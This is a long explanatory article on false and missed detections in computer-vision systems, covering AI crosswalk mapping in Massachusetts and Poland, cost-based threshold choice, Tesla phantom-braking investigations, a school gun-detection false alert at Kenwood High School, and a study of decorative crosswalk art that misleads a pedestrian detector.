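Most of the discarded polygons were smaller than 20 square metres, and some may have been pieces of real crosswalks. If a tree hides the middle of a crosswalk, the model may outline two pieces of 15 square metres each. The first rule deletes both, which wrongly adds two false positives to the count and leaves a real crosswalk off the map.

A narrow crosswalk can fall below the 20-square-metre minimum even when the model outlines it perfectly. United States rules require a zebra crossing to be at least 1.8 metres wide, so one that crosses a 9-metre road may cover only about 16 square metres. Apostolov and colleagues chose the minimum by experiment, partly to make the results uniform across years and regions.

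The model also detected some real crosswalks in car parks, which the researchers list as false positives because the inventory was for public roads. That is a reasonable definition for a road authority, but it means the 91,098 discarded polygons don't measure how often the model detected stripes that were not there.

The rules can also keep a false detection. For example, if a railing cast a large striped shadow in a corner car park 25 metres from the intersection, the second rule would accept it as an intersection crosswalk, because it doesn't require the polygon to touch a road. The researchers left out that requirement because some real crosswalks at intersections don't meet the lines in the road data. Nearly nine tenths of the crosswalks in the inventory are classed as intersection crosswalks.

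The totals may also mix two units. The model often merged the crosswalks at one junction into a single L-shaped or U-shaped polygon, and the program then counted the road segments that the polygon crossed. The 88,440 therefore seems to count crosswalks, while the total of 179,538 is labelled as polygons. These figures give at best a rough basis for saying that half of the detections were false. MassDOT's public summary, *Artificial Intelligence Framework for Crosswalk Detection Across Massachusetts*, reports 88,440 detected crosswalks and mentions neither the discarded polygons nor the audit.

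#### The 3% audit

Apostolov and colleagues aimed to check 3% of the kept crosswalks in each category by looking at the images. The last column gives the margin of error at 95% confidence, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of crosswalks checked.

| Category | In the inventory | Checked | Accuracy | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 78,308 | 1,724 | 99% | 0.5 |
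| Midblock | 6,927 | 197 | 93% | 3.6 |
| Driveway | 3,205 | 95 | 84% | 7.4 |

The 1,724 intersection checks are only 2.2% of that category, perhaps because the researchers sampled polygons, some of which contain several crosswalks. Weighting each category's accuracy by its size gives 98% accuracy for the whole inventory, which means about 1,800 entries have an error.

The checkers marked an entry as wrong if it was not a crosswalk or if it was a real crosswalk in the wrong category. The 15 or so errors among the driveway crosswalks could all be shadows, or all be midblock crosswalks in the wrong list. The audit therefore shows only that the precision for detecting crosswalks of any category is at least about 98%, apart from sampling error. If the checkers had recorded the two kinds of error separately, the same images would have given the actual figure.

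The audit also left out the discarded polygons, so it can't show how many real crosswalks the rules deleted. Checking a random 300 of them would have given an estimate. If 30 were real crosswalks, the estimate would be about 10% of the 91,098 discarded polygons, or 9,100, plus or minus about 3,000.

Comparing the two years is another way to check for false detections. About 23% of the crosswalk area in the 2021 results had no counterpart in 2019. Apostolov and colleagues attribute the difference to missed detections, worn paint and small shifts between the photographs, and suggest combining both years to get a complete list. This would find more real crosswalks but also keep the false detections from both years. Detections that appear in only one year are a good place to look for shadows mistaken for crosswalks, because shadows, unlike paint, move with the hour and season.

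### Zebra crossings on OpenStreetMap in Poland

The Massachusetts team removed false detections with rules about location. Monicz, whose two models for mapping Polish crossings were mentioned at the start, relied mainly on checking the image a second time. He wanted more complete data for a navigation app that warns drivers of crossings ahead.

According to OpenStreetMap Wiki's *YOLO crossings import*, the program selected populated areas, downloaded aerial photographs along each road and ran the detector and then the classifier on them. Finally, it skipped crossings already on the map and checked the map's history so that it would not add a crossing again for a few years after a volunteer removed it.

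Monicz made the detector permissive because data for the classifier was much faster to label. Outlining a crossing for the detector took him about 10 seconds. For the classifier, he only had to decide whether an image had a crossing at its centre, and he could label five images per second.

His agreement with the Polish volunteers set a precision target of 99.8%. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 tiles, suppose the permissive detector passes on 9,500 real crossings and 9,900 false ones, and the classifier keeps 90% of the real ones, or 8,550. To reach 99.8% precision, the classifier can let through only 17 of the 9,900 false ones.

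The project added about 38,000 crossings, give or take 2,000. At the target precision, about 76 of them would be false (0.2% of 38,000).

#### How many checks would support 99.8%

The simplest way to test the target is to draw crossings at random from the 38,000 and have a person check each one. If 0.2% of them were false, each check would have a probability of 0.998 of finding a real crossing, and the chance of finding no errors in n checks would be 0.998^n. To rule out an error rate of 0.2% or more with 95% confidence, that chance has to be 5% or less:

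0.998^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.998) ≈ 1,497

About 1,500 checks with no errors would therefore support the target. A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. For p = 0.002, that is 1,500.

If one of the checked crossings is false, the sample has to grow to about 2,370 crossings, with no second error among them. Even a map well within the target can fail the test. If only 0.1% of its crossings were false, the chance of finding no errors in 1,500 checks would be 22%.

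At 10 seconds each, 1,500 checks take a little over four hours. The wiki describes two other quality checks: Monicz measured precision on labelled test images before the release, and volunteers checked "some changesets" (batches of edits). Neither the wiki nor Monicz's account gives the number of test images or checked crossings, so readers can't tell how strongly these checks support the 99.8% figure.

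Precision among the new crossings can also differ from precision on test images, because the program skips crossings already on the map. Suppose the two models accept 100,000 sites and 99,800 are real, exactly meeting the target. If volunteers have already mapped 62,000 of the real ones, the program adds the remaining 37,800 and all 200 false ones. Then 0.53% of the additions are wrong, more than twice the agreed limit. This effect grows as the map becomes more complete.

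Monicz limited the import's speed so that reviewers could follow it over about three months. He could have stopped it and undone the edits, but he never had to. This is good evidence against a large failure, but a few hundred false crossings spread across Poland could easily have gone unnoticed.

#### The project's "false positive rate" and recall

Monicz writes that the false positive rate stayed strictly below 0.2%. That term usually means the share of places without a crossing that the detector wrongly flags, which is the false-alarm rate in the tile example. Monicz's limit applies to the share of accepted crossings that are wrong, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. In the tile example, a false-alarm rate of 0.2% would produce 1,980 false detections alongside 9,500 correct ones, for a false discovery rate of 17%.

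Monicz reports a recall of over 90% and explains it as the share of "detected crossings" that the system mapped. An earlier post, *AI-Powered Pedestrian Crossing Mapping* (NorthCrab, 2023), reports that the tool imported about 88% of all detected crossings and discarded the other 12% because of low confidence. Recall seems to be measured against the crossings that the first model proposed. If so, crossings that the first model missed don't lower it. If the first model found 90% of Poland's crossings and the second accepted 90% of those, the project would find only 81% of the country's crossings.

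A commenter on the same post pointed out that a Swiss group had already used AI to find crossings in 2016. The group put the candidates into MapRoulette, a tool that gives volunteers small mapping tasks, so a person judged each one before it reached the map. NorthCrab replied that his tool was for fully autonomous mapping and would leave the hardest crossings to people.

### Checking satellite detections from the street

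*Mind your crossings* (Ahmetovic, Manduchi and colleagues, 2017) also used two stages, but each used a different view. It searched satellite images for zebra crossings and then checked the results in Street View, extending the method of *Zebra Crossing Spotter* to a larger part of San Francisco and to areas of New York and Milan. One of the researchers had marked every zebra crossing by hand for comparison.

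| Area | False detections, before and after the check | Precision, before and after | Recall, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco (4.74 km²) | 444, 46 | 51.0%, 90.2% | 97.4%, 90.4% |
| New York (1.10 km²) | 116, 13 | 64.6%, 93.7% | 91.0%, 83.3% |
| Milan (1.69 km²) | 279, 20 | 56.5%, 94.8% | 83.0%, 77.2% |

In total, the street-level check removed 760 of 839 false detections, but also 84 of 1,032 real crossings. Trees in Milan and the shadows of tall buildings in New York hid some crossings in the satellite images, so recall in those cities was already lower before the street-level check.

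The program automatically rejected candidates with no Street View image nearby, which made up 22% of the false detections in San Francisco and 50% in Milan. This rule correctly rejects a detection on a roof, but it also rejects a real crossing on a street that Google's cars have not photographed. In San Francisco, the two sources could also disagree because their images were taken at different times. The city had repainted many crossings with stripes, and some Street View images still showed the old pair of lines.

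The San Francisco results depended heavily on the choice of test area. The satellite step made 37 false detections per square kilometre in the original test area of 1.66 square kilometres and 94 in a larger area that includes it. Precision fell from 69% to 51%. The satellite images may also have changed between the two tests, but a developer who had audited only the original area would have expected far fewer errors than the larger one produced.

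#### People as checkers

Ahmetovic et al. then asked ten colleagues and friends to correct the Milan results on a website that showed the satellite and street-level images side by side. Participants took 27 minutes on average. On average, precision rose from 94.8% to 98.9% and recall from 77.2% to 97%.

Some participants also added crossings that did not exist or deleted real ones. At least six of the ten participants removed each false detection, and an average of 7.9 did, so a single person would have caught about 79% of the false crossings.

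The audit calculation of 1,500 checks assumes that the checker recognises every false crossing. If a checker notices only 79% of them, an audit with no reported errors needs about 1,900 checks to support the same claim. People who check one marked crossing at a time should do better than the Milan participants, who sometimes lost track of which parts of the map they had covered. Having two people check each crossing separately would show how often they disagree.

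### Test areas and whole maps

Measuring recall by random checks takes much more work than measuring precision. In the tile example, the detector rejects 980,600 tiles, which include 500 missed crosswalks. A random sample of 2,000 rejected tiles would contain about one of them. To find 30, someone would have to look through almost 59,000 tiles. Researchers therefore usually mark every crosswalk in a small area and compare the detector's results with those marks.

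In *Geolocating and Grading Crosswalks using Deep Learning*, Marsden, Kudirka and colleagues mapped crosswalks in Washington, D.C. They collected photographs along the roads, ran a detector trained on 102 images, and deleted detections that lay off the road, such as solar panels and parking spaces. In a test region where they had located the crosswalks by hand, precision was 96.8% and recall was 94.9%.

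Marsden and colleagues chose a residential region that they expected to contain many crosswalks and to represent the whole city. These aims conflict because a detector has higher precision in a region with more crosswalks than average, even if it makes just as many false detections per kilometre of road.

The comparison also needs a rule for when a detection and a crosswalk on the reference map count as the same object. Verma and Ukkusuri found that the measured performance depends on the distance they allow between the two. If that distance is large, a false detection on a striped shadow can match a real crosswalk on the other side of the junction and count as correct.

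*CrosswalkNet* (2025) is a newer detector from some of the Massachusetts researchers. They measured its precision, 96.5%, on labelled image patches, including 5,053 crosswalks set aside for validation. For New Hampshire, Virginia and Maine, the evidence that it works is a set of sample images. Neither the precision figure nor the sample images come from an audit of a finished map. Researchers could compare the detector directly with the older model in Massachusetts by checking a random sample of the places where only one of them reports a crosswalk.

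### Choosing a threshold from the costs

An operator who knows the share of false detections must still decide how many to tolerate, which depends on the consequences of an error. Ahmetovic and colleagues surveyed nine specialists who teach blind people to travel independently. All four in Italy said blind pedestrians should cross at marked crossings whenever they can find them. The five in the United States did not consider marked crossings safer, and would not send someone on a detour to a marked crossing in the middle of a block. A false crossing on a blind person's map is therefore likely to change more routes in Italy than in the United States.

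Suppose a false crosswalk costs a and a missed one costs b, and a detection has a probability p of being right. Accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × b. Accepting is cheaper if

p > a / (a + b)

If a false crosswalk and a missed one are equally harmful, the operator should accept detections that are more likely right than wrong. If a false crosswalk is 20 times as harmful as a missed one, the probability p that a detection is correct has to exceed 20/21, or 95.2%. If a missed crosswalk is 20 times as harmful as a false one, p only has to exceed 1/21, or 4.8%.

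The confidence score can be used as p only if the detector is calibrated on the region's own images. A safer estimate of p is the share of correct detections in a sample checked at each confidence level. The table gives invented results for 1,000,000 tiles with 10,000 crosswalks, 300 of which score below 0.3.

| Confidence | Real crosswalks | False detections | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or more | 7,000 | 99 | 98.6% |
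| 0.9 to 0.99 | 2,000 | 891 | 69.2% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 500 | 8,910 | 5.3% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 200 | 9,900 | 2.0% |

A detection with a confidence of 0.7 is nearly always wrong here. The next table gives the weighted total of false and missed crosswalks at each threshold, with the less serious error counted as 1.

| Threshold | Equal costs | False crosswalk costs 20 | Missed crosswalk costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
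| 0.99 | 3,099 | 4,980 | 60,099 |
| 0.9 | 1,990 | 20,800 | 20,990 |
| 0.5 | 10,400 | 198,500 | 19,900 |
| 0.3 | 20,100 | 396,300 | 25,800 |

The best threshold is 0.9 if false and missed crosswalks matter equally, 0.99 if false ones matter more, and 0.5 if missed ones matter more. The 0.99 threshold fits a program that writes directly to a public map. The 0.5 threshold fits a project where a person checks every detection, since deleting a false crosswalk takes seconds and finding a missed one means searching the whole area. Ahmetovic and colleagues tuned their system for high recall for this reason.

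A precision target such as Monicz's 99.8% is an average over all accepted crossings, so the least certain ones can be much less reliable. If he had required each crossing to have a 99.8% chance of being right, the formula would imply that one false crossing is as bad as 499 missing ones.

The best threshold can also change when the operator moves to a new region, even if the detector and the harm from each type of error stay the same. Suppose only 1,000 of the next 1,000,000 tiles contain a crosswalk. The detections between 0.9 and 0.99 would then include about 200 real crosswalks and 900 false ones, so only 18% would be right. If a false detection is as bad as a missed crosswalk, the operator should reject these detections by raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99.

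## False detections in driving and security systems

A false crosswalk on a map can stay there until someone notices and deletes it. But a car that falsely detects an obstacle on a motorway may brake within a second, and a school camera that falsely detects a gun may bring armed police to a student. These systems therefore need fast checks between the detection and the action.

### From the camera to the brakes

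Suppose a car's forward-facing camera takes 30 pictures, or frames, per second. The detector looks for vehicles and people in each frame. A tracking program links detections that seem to belong to the same object and estimates its distance and speed, sometimes with help from radar. A decision program then calculates whether the object is in the car's path and how soon the car would reach it. At 30 metres per second (67 mph), the car would reach a stationary object 60 metres ahead in two seconds.

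One simple check is to ignore an object until the detector has found it in several frames in a row. Suppose the detector has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false detection in each frame. With 108,000 frames an hour, it makes 108 false detections an hour. If the errors are independent, the chance of a false detection in three given consecutive frames is

0.001³ = 0.000000001

or one in a billion. The car would then react to a random error about once in 9,300 hours of driving. The check delays its reaction to a real obstacle by two frames, during which it travels 2 metres.

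A shadow across the road is different because it stays in view. Suppose it is visible for two seconds, or 60 frames, and the detector mistakes it for an obstacle in a random half of them. The chance of at least three errors in a row is more than 99%. Requiring a full second of continuous detection would stop the car from reacting to this shadow, but the car would also travel 30 metres before reacting to a real obstacle. If the detector mistook the shadow for an obstacle in all 60 frames, the car would react to it even with this requirement.

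The frames are more useful if the program also compares how the object changes between them. As the car approaches, the back of a lorry looks taller, while a shadow stays flat on the road. A program that estimates height from these changes could reject the shadow even if the detector's confidence stayed high.

A second sensor can also help. Radar sends out radio waves and measures their echoes, and a shadow doesn't produce an echo. A car that brakes only when camera and radar agree should therefore ignore a shadow, unless something nearby, such as a metal plate or a bridge, reflects the waves. But the car would also miss more real obstacles. If the camera detects 99% of stopped vehicles and the radar independently detects 95%, both sensors will detect the same vehicle only about 94% of the time, so the share missed rises from 1% to 6%. Braking when either sensor detects something would miss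 only 0.05%, but the car would brake for either sensor's false detections.

A car can brake unexpectedly even without a false detection. For example, the detector may correctly find a lorry in the next lane, but the tracking program may then place it in the car's own lane. The driver would see an empty lane ahead, just as with a false detection.

### The Tesla investigation

In February 2022 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating unexpected braking in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. Drivers called it "phantom braking". NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to do anything. Its closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2026), covers 695,000 cars and lists 1,182 complaints to the agency, 25,731 reports from Tesla and no crashes.

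The complaints concerned cruise control and Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance features. NHTSA treated automatic emergency braking, which works even when those features are off, as a separate system. Typically, a car at highway speed slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the slowdown. Drivers reported no vehicle ahead in their lane, and many mentioned sunny weather and shadows on the road.

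NHTSA did not conclude that shadows caused the braking. Fast roads often have shadows in sunny weather, so drivers could mention shadows frequently even if the shadows had no effect. As with the glare in the photographs of Sunset Boulevard, an investigator would need to know how often shadows were present when nothing went wrong. The investigator would also need the camera images and the detector's output to see what the car had reacted to.

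NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data "aligned with" the company's switch in mid-2021 from combining radar and cameras to using cameras alone. This fits the idea that radar had been preventing some false reactions. But the investigation's summary gives no braking rates for cars with and without radar, and a software change at the same time could have had a similar effect.

#### What changed the number of complaints

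NHTSA had received 99 complaints by the end of 2021. The closing summary gives 314 by the day the investigation opened, but the opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), gives 354. Less than three months later, NHTSA (2022) told Tesla in a letter that it had received 758.

More owners probably complained because they had heard about the investigation, since the braking problem itself could hardly have doubled in that time. NHTSA notes that the complaints coincided with the opening of the investigation, an earlier recall and media coverage. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 meant to reduce unexpected braking, and reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates may have worked, but owners may also have lost interest in reporting or got used to the behaviour, and the counts alone aren't enough to tell these explanations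 apart.

NHTSA closed the case because the braking had caused no known collisions and the demonstrated hazard was low. It added that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

### Trucks and other cars

NHTSA usually starts with a preliminary evaluation and moves to a more detailed engineering analysis if it still has concerns. It has opened engineering analyses of several other vehicles whose automatic emergency braking reportedly activated with nothing in the way. The table includes the Tesla case for comparison.

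| Vehicles and model years | Stage reached | Complaints to NHTSA | Reports from the manufacturer | Crashes reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–2022 | Closed, June 2026 | 1,182 | 25,731 | 0 |
| Freightliner Cascadia and Western Star 5700 trucks, 2017–2022 | Engineering analysis, October 2025 | 32 | 345 | 24 |
| Volkswagen Atlas, 2018–2019 | Engineering analysis, December 2024 | 69 | 292 | 2 |
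| Honda Insight and Passport, 2019–2022 | Engineering analysis, 2025 | 106 | 412 | 3 |

NHTSA counted 1,294 complaints, 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries in a separate engineering analysis of Honda CR-V and Accord cars that began in 2024. Investigators were still assessing these allegations.

In the truck investigation, three versions of the Detroit Assurance braking system had similar failure rates, while trucks of the same model and year with Wabco OnGuard had a significantly lower rate of claims, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). Because the trucks shared a model and year, the braking system itself is more likely to account for the difference, but the summary doesn't report how far each group had driven. Daimler, which makes the trucks, said that nearly all false activations were very brief and slowed the truck by about 5 mph. After NHTSA removed duplicates, the 347 reports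 still included 24 with a crash and one with a death.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) reports that the 2019 Atlas had the highest rate of such incidents among comparable Volkswagens, while the 2018 Atlas was similar to the others. NHTSA therefore narrowed its engineering analysis to the 2019 cars. Many owners said that dealers couldn't reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. A dealer who tests the car on a different road at a different time of day may not encounter the scene that triggered the braking.

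Two recalls attribute unexpected braking more specifically to the front camera. GM (2024) recalled about 55,840 Chevrolet Colorado and GMC Canyon pickups because a front camera module could trigger emergency braking in a "non-collision situation". GM knew of five accidents and three injuries. In 2026, Hyundai recalled Santa Cruz pickups and Tucson SUVs from model years 2025 and 2026 because software in the front cameras could apply the brakes unexpectedly. Consumer Reports (2026) gives 376 reports, including four crashes in which another vehicle hit the Hyundai from behind. Both companies chose to fix the fault with a software update. These descriptions make a false detection more plausible than a mechanical brake fault, but they don't identify what triggered the braking, such as a shadow or road marking.

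#### Reports without miles or images

The table also shows that complaint totals are unreliable for comparing manufacturers. NHTSA received about one complaint for every four reports that Volkswagen supplied, but only one for every 22 from Tesla. Tesla owners may have been more likely to contact the company directly, or Tesla may have recorded milder events than Volkswagen did. The gap between the two companies is much smaller in the complaints to NHTSA than in the companies' own figures.

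The number of reports is also not the number of cars affected. NHTSA counts 25,900 reports for Tesla after removing duplicates. Its summary also gives a count of 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers, but NHTSA doesn't explain which reports that count covers. Dividing 25,900 by 695,000 would therefore not give a reliable share of cars affected.

Calculating a rate of unexpected braking also requires the distance driven. If each of the 695,000 Teslas had driven 1,000 miles with the relevant features switched on, the 25,900 reports would amount to one every 27,000 miles. If each had driven 10,000 miles, the figure would be one every 270,000 miles. The actual rate of braking would be higher in either case, since many drivers never report an event that lasts two seconds.

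NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists the reference numbers of all 1,182 Tesla complaints, which researchers can use to look up what drivers wrote. These accounts can reveal a pattern worth investigating, such as braking on sunny roads, but they can't establish whether a car braked because the detector mistook a shadow for an object with a confidence of 0.93, because a tracking error placed a real vehicle in the wrong lane, or for some other reason.

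### The crisp packet at Kenwood High School

Security systems often have a person review a detection before anyone acts on it. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025, the reviewers rejected a false alert, but police still came and handcuffed a student.

The school district uses Omnilert, a program that searches security camera footage for guns. It introduced the system in 2023 and had equipped all its schools by spring 2024. The district says the system uses over 7,000 cameras, while the state's Inspector General for Education later put the number at 9,500. When Omnilert detects a possible gun, trained safety staff look at the image and either validate the alert, which means notifying the police, or cancel it. Other staff receive the alerts and cancellations for information only.

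Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police department safety facilitator review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
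| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives |

The student, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had been eating crisps with friends after football practice. He told The Baltimore Banner that he had put the empty packet in his pocket a few minutes before officers arrived, pointed guns at him and ordered him to the ground. They searched him and found only the packet.

#### What Omnilert flagged

Explanations of the alert differ. An Omnilert spokesperson quoted in Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School AI Security* blamed the lighting, the packet's colours and the way Allen was holding it. ABC17 News quotes Allen as saying he was holding the packet with "two hands and one finger out". According to The Baltimore Banner, the inspector general's report concluded that the system had reacted to the movement, position and angle of his hand, and described an unidentified item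 extending slightly beyond his fingers, near his hip or pocket.

The packet and the hand could both have contributed to the detection, since a detector uses the whole pattern in that part of the image. None of these accounts describes running the detector again with the packet removed or the hand changed, so they are interpretations of one picture. The published accounts also don't give the detector's confidence.

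Allen's family also asked whether race played a part, because he is Black. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general found no evidence of bias. According to the Banner, the reason is that the software doesn't consider race and looks only at moving objects. That reason is weak, because a detector can make more errors for one group without any information about race, for example if a dark object is harder to distinguish from a dark hand. One alert can't settle the question, so an investigator would need to compare false alerts for different groups over similar amounts of footage. Allen's grandfather still believes that race affected the alert, and asks whether the principal would have reacted the same way to white students.

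#### How the cancelled alert reached the police

Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them from the police department. The principal opened a link in a text message and enlarged the image to look at Allen's hand. The inspector general found that someone doing this on a phone could overlook the cancellation message. The principal noticed that message only after police had cleared the school grounds.

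Sending an unreviewed alert to more people makes this kind of failure more likely. Suppose each of 15 recipients has a 98% chance of seeing a cancellation before acting on the alert. If they act independently, the chance that all of them see it is

0.98^15 ≈ 0.74

so in about a quarter of cancelled alerts, at least one person could act on outdated information. The system could instead notify the other recipients only after the reviewers had validated an alert. At Kenwood this would have delayed the message by about two minutes, a serious cost if the gun had been real, but the principal would never have received it.

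The inspector general recommended that the district train staff and police twice a year and review how many people get alerts. Investigators had heard that administrators received in-person training before the system went live, but couldn't verify this because there were no attendance records. The district said it would adopt the recommendations and had already retrained administrators and police.

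#### Thousands of alerts

The district has received thousands of alerts since 2023, according to the inspector general, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The rest were therefore false alarms or harmless situations that staff could resolve themselves. The figure doesn't show how many of the alerts that required a police call involved a real gun, or how many guns the system missed.

A gun-detection system in schools can have a very low error rate per hour of footage and still send mostly false alerts, because guns in schools are rare. Suppose 7,000 cameras run day and night and produce five false alerts a day. That is one for every 33,600 hours, yet reviewers would see more than 1,800 false alerts a year. After hundreds of false alerts, a reviewer might cancel a real one too quickly.

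School officials said Omnilert had worked as intended, which makes sense if its purpose is to flag anything that might be a gun and leave the decision to people. By that standard, a false alert isn't a malfunction, so a vendor could report few malfunctions even if nearly all its alerts were false.

### Pedestrians and painted crosswalks

Paint on the ground can also make a detector miss a real person or report one who isn't there. *Understanding the Risks of Asphalt Art on the Reliability of Surveillance Perception* (Ma, Enan and colleagues, 2025) tested both effects with decorative crosswalk designs.

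The researchers recorded an hour of video from one fixed camera at a junction on the Clemson University campus in South Carolina. They discarded frames without pedestrians, which left 514 images. They used 360 of these to train the detector YOLOv7 to find people, 77 for validation and 77 for testing. A program then placed nine real mural designs on the crosswalks in the test images and pasted the pedestrians back on top, so the people looked the same in every version.

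The researchers also tried to create a harmful design by generating images with ChatGPT, testing them on the detector and refining them by trial and error. They ended up with simple fish, drawn to resemble human shapes, on a purple and orange background.

The table shows selected results. The middle column gives recall at the threshold that best balanced precision and recall. The last column gives the share of detections that were false at a fixed threshold of 0.3.

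| Crosswalk | Real people found | False share of detections |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 0.9% |
| White stripes on a plain colour | 100% | 0.9% |
| White stripes on a pattern (worse of two) | 94.5% | 2.8% |
| Freeform art (worse of two) | 70.9% | 3.0% |
| Birds | 70.0% | 1.4% |
| Fish designed to mislead | 51.8% | 54.4% |

The ordinary murals mostly made the detector miss real people. They added few false detections, even when the detector missed 30% of the pedestrians. Only the fish also made it detect many people who weren't there.

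The two columns use different thresholds, which matters a lot for the fish. At the threshold used for recall, precision was 98.3%, so fewer than 2% of the detections were false. That threshold must have been well above 0.3, and most of the false detections of people must have scored between 0.3 and that threshold. An operator could remove nearly all of them by raising the threshold, but the detector would then find only about half of the real people.

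Ma and colleagues also added calculated noise to two of the murals to make the detector miss more people, but this failed. The noise had no effect on the plain coloured design, and on the freeform art, recall rose slightly, from 70.9% to 73.6%. The researchers report a slight drop in the share of detections that were false, but their figures show an increase from 3.0% to 3.7%. They suggest that YOLOv7 resisted the noise because its training includes randomly altered images.

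These experiments took place entirely on a computer, without the wear, reflections and changing light that would affect real paint. The training and test images also came from the same camera and hour of footage, which probably helps explain the nearly perfect results on the original crosswalk. Every image contained at least one pedestrian, so the study can't show how often the detector would report a person on an empty mural.

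If a fixed camera mistook a painted fish for a person, checking several frames would not remove the error, since the fish would be in all of them. Comparing frames over a longer period could, because a detection that stays in exactly the same spot for six hours, including at night, is probably not a person. A moving car can't use this check because it passes the mural in seconds. Checking several frames would also fail to rule out a picture projected onto the road if it stayed in view of the car's camera long enough, although radar would detect no solid body there.

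### What the different records count

The evidence comes from records made for different purposes. These records can't be added together, and most don't include how much driving or footage produced the errors.

| Record | What it counts | What it leaves out | Amount of driving or footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to a regulator | Events that someone noticed and reported | Unreported events, and usually the images and confidence scores | Usually unknown |
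| Incident database based on news reports | Events that journalists covered | Most errors that caused no harm | Unknown |
| Company or school log | Alerts, or reports from customers | Targets that the system missed, unless someone reported them | Often measurable, but not always public |
| Independent test | Errors on a chosen set of images | Conditions outside the test | Known |

An incident database might include the Kenwood alert because police drew their guns there. It would probably leave out the thousands of other alerts in the same district, even if many came from equally bad detections. A catalogue of selected errors has the same limitation, but inclusion in an incident database also depends on what happened after the detection, not only on the detector.

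A company's log could be the most informative record. For each braking event or alert, it could store the images, the confidence, the data from other sensors and any reviewer's decision. It could also record the total miles or camera-hours. An outside auditor could check a random sample of the events. To look for missed objects, the auditor would also need samples of driving or footage in which the system did nothing.

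The amount of testing needed depends on how rare the error is meant to be. A tester who wants to show with 95% confidence that a car brakes without cause less than once in 100,000 miles needs about 300,000 miles with no such event, by the rule of three from the audit of the Polish crosswalk map. The 77 test images in the asphalt art study, taken at two frames per second, amount to less than 40 seconds of video. That is enough to show that a mural can make a detector fail, but far too little to estimate how often a camera would raise a false alarm in a year.
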